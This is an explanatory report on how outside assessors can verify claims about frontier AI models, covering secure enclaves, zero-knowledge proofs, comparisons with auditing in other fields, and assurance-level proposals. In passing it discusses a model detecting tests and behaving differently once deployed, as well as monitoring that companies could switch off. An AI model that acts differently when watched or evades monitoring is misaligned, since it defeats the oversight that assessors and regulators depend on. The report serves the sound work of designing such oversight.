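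Classified testing also tends to narrow the range of risks examined. The June order covers only hacking. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, most of which outsiders could study without a clearance.

Secrecy has a technical justification, since published questions soon stop being a fair test and published weaknesses help attackers. But these reasons apply much more to questions and methods than to results. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's public work on flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

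### What a public summary must contain

The official accounts of Mythos Preview and Fable 5, both about hacking, show that some summaries disclose much less than they could. The UK report gives its figures without explaining how to carry out an attack.

| What a reader needs | AI Security Institute on Mythos Preview | Anthropic on CAISI's test of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's own words | Yes | No, the developer's paraphrase |
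| The task and number of attempts | Ten attempts at a 32-step attack | Not given |
| Resources | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Not given |
| Result | Three successes, 22 steps on average | "Extraordinarily strong" |
| Comparison | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps | Old and new safeguards, without figures |
| Limits | No defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms | None from CAISI |
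| Who could edit or block the text | Not stated | Not stated |

A summary of the Fable 5 test could have filled most of these gaps in a few sentences. To take an invented example, CAISI might have written that four people attacked the new filter for 120 hours and found two methods that each unlocked one hacking task, but none that unlocked most of them. It might have added that the team tested again after the developer had fixed both. This would let readers judge how hard the team had tried without showing attackers how either method worked.

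When the danger threshold is secret, the agency can still say whether it fixed the threshold before the test and whether the model crossed it. It can also safely publish the basic details that any test report needs, such as the exact model version and which safeguards were on. It should add which dangers it did not test and whether the developer or a minister changed the text, which even the UK report leaves out.

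Readers also need to know when to expect a summary. If an agency published only the passes, the public couldn't tell a model that failed from one the agency never tested. A public list of every test, with a deadline for each summary, would at least let people see when a result is missing.

Citizens cannot check a secret result by reading a summary of it, but a separate team with security clearance could check it for them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving this role to federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money. It accepts that another assessor would take extra time and resources, but points out that these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff.

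## Methods for checking claims without exposing secrets

Every extra team that checks a secret result also learns the secret, so researchers are developing ways to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the difficulty as a mutual privacy problem. The developer wants to hide its model's weights, design and training data from competitors, and the details of its safeguards from attackers. The assessor wants to hide the test questions, so that nobody can train a model on them or misuse them. If P is what a party wants to keep private and R is what it requires from the other party, the problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

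P(developer) ∩ R(assessor) and P(assessor) ∩ R(developer)

The second overlap is less obvious, since a developer can have its model tested without reading the questions. But the developer wants to be sure the assessor stays within agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch what the assessor types.

Current practice mostly protects the developer. When assessors work through the developer's interface, the developer receives their questions in readable form. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but outsiders can't verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tried OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

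### What outside access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of different kinds of access to closed models. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

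| What the assessor can reach | Risks that RUSI rates high | Some of the proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Discovery of ways round the safeguards | A limited period for attacks; an agreement on how to disclose weaknesses |
| Weights and internal activity, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; computers that block exports |
| Weights and safety controls, to change | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the job | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment; logins that expire automatically |
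| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; tools that detect data leaving |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts the job | Expiring logins; a checklist for ending access |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the job | Hardware security keys; the fewest permissions that the work needs |

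These ratings are expert judgements, which the RUSI team calls indicative. Even the first row, which covers the most limited access, includes a high risk rating. But developers often hire assessors to find ways round the safeguards, so the danger is mainly in how assessors store and report their findings.

Documented leaks are scarce. The closest case in the RUSI paper is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company working for Anthropic left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Salesloft's chatbot, an outside product connected to the business software Salesforce, and used them to take large volumes of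 customer data.

No company in these cases had hired the leaker to check a safety claim. Hurel and colleagues state that their examples do not all come from assessments and that public disclosure of incidents is limited, so the short list is only weak evidence that assessors are safe. The LLaMA case does show why developers refuse to send out copies of their weights, since Meta could not recall the model once it had spread.

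Test questions also leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of this in about half of 31 models. A score can therefore be inflated without anyone intending to cheat. The tests in that work were published, so the finding does not show that developers train on questions they receive in confidence.

### Supervised rooms and remote interfaces

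The simplest protection is to have assessors work on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did when they read OpenAI's logs. The weights never leave the building, and staff can watch the assessors work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs technical infrastructure that scales better than secure rooms and tight limits on questions. A supervised room also doesn't protect the assessors' secrets, because they type their questions into the developer's machines.

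A remote interface spares assessors the travel and can let them do more than chat with the model. For example, the developer could run an assessor's program on the model's weights and send back only the results. In one design that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer must read and approve every program first, so it learns the assessor's methods as well as the questions.

More detailed output can also reveal secrets about the model. For example, a determined user can work out some of the model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Bucknall and colleagues suggest handling this risk with contracts, and perhaps software that detects suspicious patterns of queries.

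Another low-technology option is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new invention, but the developer would have to give up some control, and the two sides would have to find someone they both trust.

### How an enclave keeps two secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements so that anyone can verify they came from genuine hardware. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. Someone who opened the machine and copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

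Encryption keeps the operator out, but each party also needs to know what the program inside will do with its data. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware showing which program ran, answers this question. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. Trask and colleagues describe the process:

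1. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash.
2. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the party has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.
3. The party, or someone it trusts, builds the agreed program from its public source code and compares the hashes.
4. If they match, the party encrypts its secrets so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

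If a developer wants to hide parts of its program as well as its weights, software can check that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The two parties no longer have to trust each other with their secrets, but they must trust the hardware's manufacturer, including not to collude with the cloud company that runs the machine. They also depend on the software and the chip having no serious flaw. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) cite several kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. They suggest repeating a test on different makes of hardware, so that readers can choose which to trust. But then breaking any one of the enclaves would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

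### One test from start to finish

In this example, an assessor wants to measure how often a model gives toxic answers. The steps broadly follow Schnabl and colleagues' design, except that both sides publish their fingerprints in advance. The fingerprints shown are made up and shortened.

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model, 7f3a, which reveals nothing useful about the weights.
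2. The assessor publishes the fingerprint of its test, c21e. The test includes 500 questions and the program that grades the answers, so the assessor can no longer swap a question unnoticed.
3. One of them starts an enclave, and both check its attestation.
4. Both upload their encrypted files. The enclave's software decrypts them, recalculates the two fingerprints and stops if either differs from the published one.
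5. The software puts the questions to the model in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the result. It counts 12 toxic answers, or 2.4%.
6. The chip signs a statement that model 7f3a scored 2.4% on test c21e, along with the fingerprint of the enclave's software. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

Anyone can check the signature without seeing the model's weights or the test questions. The developer can't claim a better score, and the assessor can't later attribute the score to a different test.

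### Checking the model on sale

The log entry is about model 7f3a, but a customer of an ordinary chatbot receives only text. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the customer cannot tell which model wrote the text, or whether the company compressed the model more than it advertised or cut the answer short. Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by quietly using a smaller model.

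Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in enclaves too. When the service starts, the enclave's software fetches the test result from the log, calculates the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and stops if the fingerprint doesn't match the test result. The customer's software checks the attestation before it sends a prompt. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model's fingerprint and the test score. The customer could later show this statement to a regulator.

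The check fails if the company serves the model from ordinary computers, because it could then display the fingerprint 7f3a on its website while running a different model. An honest company can also lose its matching result, because any update to the weights produces a new fingerprint, even if the model behaves exactly as before. The company must then repeat the test to get another match.

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave, so they tested the compressed version. Their method can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, and they would let a developer offer the compressed model as an approximation of the full one. But their compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam and the full model scored 58.9%, so a score for one version doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

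The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the model's answers. If it covers only the weights, the company can change the standing instructions, filters or tools without changing the fingerprint.

An AI model that can recognise a test may behave differently once deployed, even if its fingerprint matches that of the tested model. Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to argue that assessors should keep their methods private. The company's cars contained software that detected the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the emission controls properly only then. Comparing fingerprints would not have exposed this, because the cars in the test and the cars on the road could have run identical software.

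### Enclave trials so far

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK institute. The partners ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

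*Attestable Audits* used a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters (weights). Its enclave had no graphics chip, the hardware that normally runs such models, and produced 1.84 tokens a second. An uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip produced 202. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes outside it. The cost was $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 outside it. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, so most of the extra cost comes from the slow processor, and the enclave roughly doubles the total. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with suitable graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

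Graphics chips with enclaves made it possible to test a commercial model in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. One tester, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used questions that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never put to any model, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of harmful content specific to Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the Gemini tests as the step missing from the 2024 pilot, because both sides now had confidential material to protect.

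The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, lists weaknesses that the announcement leaves out. The team could not rewrite all of Google's program with public components, so some of the code that handled the questions went uninspected, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Google both signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud company, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test.

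The pilot is therefore good evidence that organisations with real secrets can agree to work this way, but weaker evidence that Google could not have obtained the questions. The paper reports no safety scores, so readers learn nothing new from the pilot about Gemini's safety. The paper's figure for the slowdown, under 5%, comes from the chip maker Nvidia's account of its own hardware.

The largest models are harder to check this way because they don't fit on one chip. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 13 such chips to hold its weights, and Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Enclaves would have to span a cluster of machines joined by encrypted links. The team has not yet built such a system. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, the timing of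 messages between the chips could also leak information about the model.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI test, the statement would be that the model with a certain fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. The proof depends on mathematics and correctly written software, so nobody has to trust a chip's manufacturer.

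Such proofs exploit the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. If a developer claims that C is the product of A and B, a checker can choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare

A × (B × r) with C × r

This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. The two results always agree if C is correct. If C is wrong, and the checker picks each number in r from about two billion possibilities and calculates modulo a prime of that size, the chance that they still agree is at most about one in two billion. Practical systems apply more elaborate random checks to the whole calculation. They also require the developer to commit to its weights in a form that keeps them hidden, so the checker never sees A or B.

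In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with private weights had achieved a stated score on public questions. This is enough for a reader when the test is public. When the test must also stay secret, the method still protects the weights, but, as Bucknall and colleagues object, the developer sees the whole test.

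Proofs have since become practical for much larger models, although each system involves a trade-off. The zkLLM figures are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The rest are from Solberg, who built Sable and compares it with Anthropic's system, FlashProve.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Keeps the weights secret? |
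|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kilobytes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 19 megabytes | Yes |

The paper that timed zkLLM also proposes a faster method that checks only selected parts of the calculation. A customer can verify a proof made this way in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. But the proof includes some of the model's weights, so the method is less suitable for a developer that wants to keep them secret.

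A Sable proof covering 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Proving a test of 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip and cost $64, which is affordable for a safety claim. Tests of AI agents are far longer. At Sable's speed, proving one full-length attempt at the UK institute's simulated network attack, which has a limit of 100 million tokens, would take about 26 days on one chip, even for the much smaller model Sable was measured on. The longest sequence Solberg measured is 16,384 tokens. Each proof also leaks a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model.

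FlashProve comes closest to handling the largest models and hides the weights, but its proofs cover less of each conversation. It handles stretches of 1,024 tokens and, by default, proves only the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. A company could still cut a reply short, because the system would accept the shortened version as complete. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters per token, so proving its output takes much less computation than its total size suggests.

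Both newer systems produce proofs about a modified version of the model. Ordinary models use approximate decimal arithmetic, which gives slightly different results on different hardware, but a proof needs an exact calculation. Solberg therefore built a whole-number version of Qwen2.5, which chose the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. A proof about the whole-number version applies to the product only if the company also serves that version to customers.

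### A proven test can still be a bad test

Enclaves and proofs show that a particular test produced a particular score. The signature on the result is valid even if the questions are too easy or the grading program misses harmful answers. In the worked example, a reader would know that the model scored 2.4% on test c21e, but not whether the test's questions resemble anything a real user would ask.

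Secrecy makes a bad test harder to spot, and Truong, Wang and colleagues note that private benchmarks raise their own problems of trust. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting assessors and keeping only the sensitive tests private. Publishing a fingerprint of the test questions is another partial remedy. When the test is too old to be worth protecting, the assessor can release the questions, and anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint. Critics could then judge the test fairly, though probably after the model had been on sale for some time.

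A developer can also choose which true result to advertise. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one company tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. An enclave can prevent this on a given test if its software posts every run to the log automatically, but it can't stop a developer from practising on similar questions elsewhere.

Hiding the test from the developer can make it harder for assessors to find problems. After METR, then called ARC, audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give assessors more access and information, and that independence may be worth having assessors rediscover some things the developer already knew.

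The methods also suit a fixed list of questions much better than an open-ended investigation. Both sides must approve a program before an enclave runs it, which is awkward for an investigator who changes plans in response to unexpected findings. If METR and OpenAI had needed to approve a program on the first day of their six-day investigation, it probably would not have checked for what the team discovered on the last day.

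## Evidence from auditors in other fields

Cryptography can confirm that a model got a given score on a test, but people still choose the test and decide what to write about the result. In AI, those people usually work with the developer's permission, and the developer sometimes pays them. Nobody has measured how much this distorts their reports. Economists have been able to measure the equivalent distortion among pollution auditors because a second team can repeat the reading at the same chimney.

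### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant picks and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules include strong safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

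Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all privately agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

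The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Usual arrangement | Changed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit |
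| Repeat checks | None that the auditors knew of | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings matched the repeat checks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the plants' own auditors had reported about 85%. For dust and soot, the auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, while the colleges found 19% there.

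The changed arrangement reduced this false reporting by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five. Roughly six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

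The regulator's habits probably explain that pattern, since honest audits changed what plants did where a bad audit was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

#### What the trial can't separate

Every plant in the changed group got all the changes at once, so the trial can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes one by one, and they argue that some would fail alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee instead of spending it on the audit. An auditor who faced repeat checks but still needed the plant's business would profit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, their fee would not have covered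 the cost of the samples.

When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but it started for all those plants' auditors at once, so other changes at the turn of the year could also have contributed.

The trial counts against the idea that the new rules just attracted more honest auditors. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules in the second year. Over the whole trial, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules. Comparing these firms' reports with the repeat checks gives a result in the same direction, but it is too noisy to be conclusive.

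The reform did not get more plants to submit audits. Roughly 30% of plants submitted none in each year, with no significant difference between the two groups. The study also covered only two years, and the people doing the repeat checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Enron and the oversight of accountants

Even a large firm with a famous name to protect can fail as an auditor. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's biggest accounting firms. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

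Enron is a single case, remembered because it was extreme, but research on credit ratings covers many companies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. The Act also restricts the other services a firm can sell to a company it audits. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, wanted the Act to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left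 that out.

The reform made a dishonest audit riskier for the accountant and limited the consulting income that had compromised Andersen, but American companies still hire and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. When Duflo and colleagues published that experiment, they knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

### TÜV: inspectors that an industry built for itself

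In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. According to Koivula and Tlaie, this was the beginning of the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

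An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money when it misses a crack, so it has a reason to look hard. The owners also wanted to know about cracks, since the boilers were on their own premises. An AI developer, however, would bear only part of the loss if its model helped a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are much harder to insure than car accidents because they are global and could hit everyone at once, and they want liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm.

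The account of TÜV's founding is good evidence that an industry can create an inspectorate without waiting for a government. It includes no figures on how often TÜV's inspectors miss faults, and it provides no evidence on whether such an inspectorate reports more honestly than Gujarat's auditors did.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has gone further and made audits of AI compulsory. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify applicants. For software that selects people, the main result is the impact ratio:

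impact ratio = share of a group that the software selects ÷ share of the most-selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio far below 0.8 can still comply.

Few employers have posted audits or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search by 155 students, who spent up to half an hour on each employer in late 2023. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

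A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output decides the matter alone, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human judgement. Each employer judges whether its own use meets that test, so two companies with identical software can reach opposite answers. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, which the researchers call "null compliance".

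The posted audits reported few bad results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that figure. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, which keeps even an honest auditor's findings from the public. This is plausible because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published bad result could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

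In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report that they had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They conclude that even the published audits are poor measures of bias, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. For example, if the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women who stated their sex, the ratio of selection rates is 0.9, which suggests little bias. But if it also rejected 20 women who left the question blank, the true ratio is 0.75.

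For software that gives scores, the audit compares how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 5%. Two groups could have the same share of people above the median and very different shares in the top 5%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide what access and evidence an audit needs. Most employers lease their software, so a vendor that the law doesn't regulate holds the training data and the code.

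#### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in the law's first two years. City staff had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the state's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department, and the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer.

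The 17 are possible breaches, and the city disputes that non-compliance is widespread. It blamed limited resources and fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. (Timko and Schmidt's firm advises employers on these audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

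Enforcement may be improving. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the responsible department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. Connecticut has passed a law on hiring software that draws on New York's but requires notices instead of audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias tests as evidence.

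### What carries over to advanced AI

AI assessors face almost the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. An auditor who reported the truth could lose a client, and an AI assessor who does so can lose access to the next model. Central payment, which several proposals for a shared assessment fund would bring to AI, would therefore fix only part of the problem. METR already takes no fees from developers but still depends on their invitations. When auditors in Gujarat were paid centrally, plants also could not dismiss them, and AI developers would have to give up the same power over their assessors.

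Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. The trial had hundreds of plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms. Advanced AI has a handful of developers and perhaps as many organisations able to assess them, some of which specialise in biology or hacking. After excluding assessors with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, a regulator might have only one left to choose from. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may work better when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as with a company's accounts. Longer assignments would suit AI, since METR's investigators did not properly understand the Hugging Face attack until their last day.

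A small market may help keep assessors honest, because everyone knows everyone and a single scandal could ruin an assessor. Duflo and colleagues think reputation counts for more in concentrated markets, but they add that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without a regulator.

The biggest difference between these audits and AI safety assessments is in measurement. An engineering college could check an auditor because both used the same method on the same pipe, so a large gap between their readings suggested a false report. Two honest AI teams can attack the same safeguard and get different results because one thought of a better prompt. Paying them for agreement would encourage both to run the same easy test. Repeat checks are still practical for fixed tests, where a second team can use the same questions and grading rules.

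For open-ended work, a better check would be to give assessors some models with planted flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that recommends testing auditors in general in much the same way, by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. A regulator could use methods from the auditing games to find out which assessors miss flaws and which raise false alarms. It would learn less about whether they report honestly when they know that a model is real and the developer is watching.

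AI products also change too fast for a yearly audit. A boiler inspected in March is the same boiler in September, but Claude Mythos went through three versions between April and September 2026. A repeat check two weeks after an assessment would work only if the developer had kept the tested version unchanged. An annual audit could cover things that change more slowly, such as who can switch off the monitoring, how staff handle incidents and whether the company keeps its records. Assessors could test each new model separately.

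The Gujarat plants cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could cut off their electricity. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. Outside findings about AI seldom have such consequences, and the Belfer Center team found no adequate public response to 86% of the significant ones. Better incentives for assessors would make their reports more accurate but would not by themselves make developers fix the problems they report.

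New York's experience shows the risk of letting companies decide whether a law covers them. A rule for advanced AI can instead use a trigger that outsiders can estimate, such as the EU's threshold for training computation. It could also require the assessor to file every completed report with the regulator, so that a developer could not pay for an assessment and then withhold it.

#### Trade secrets

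Trade secrets, which developers often cite in response to calls for inspection, don't prevent inspection in other fields. Nuclear and aviation inspectors handle them, as Heidy Khlaaf points out, and financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts.

AI does differ in how much harm a single leak can do. Someone who steals a reactor's drawings still has to build the reactor, but someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it. That is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave, and to vet anyone with access to them. It is a much weaker reason to keep assessors from reading incident records or interviewing staff, since neither requires a copy of the weights.

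## Laws and proposals for vetting assessors

Most rules for vetting outside assessors of AI developers are new or not yet in force, so there is little record of how they work in practice. Their texts still show what an assessor could do and how a developer could avoid an unwelcome result. The main points to compare are who decides that an assessor is qualified, who chooses and pays it, what it may see (such as the developer's incident records), who may redact its report, and what happens after a bad finding.

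### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust. It uses levels because two audits that both report no serious problems can deserve very different amounts of confidence.

| Level | What it requires | What a good result supports | Feasible in January 2026? |
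|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the company | The company's practices, as well as one system, match its claims | Yes, as a near-term goal |
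| AAL-3 | Examination of the full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | The company as a whole matches its claims, though serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring software catches AI agents that break the rules. An AAL-1 auditor might test a copy of the software and have to assume that staff use the same version at work. An AAL-2 auditor could check this by reading incident records and interviewing staff. An AAL-3 auditor might also search for agents running outside the monitored systems. At AAL-4 the checks would continue after the visit, so the company couldn't switch the software off unnoticed once the auditor left.

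The levels rate the evidence, not the company, so an AAL-4 audit could find with high confidence that a developer is careless. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than any arrangement that existed when Brundage and colleagues wrote, but METR will have to show in its reports how much it still accepted without verification.

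The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm there before it is released. They would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's results. They would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would get the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public might get a redacted version.

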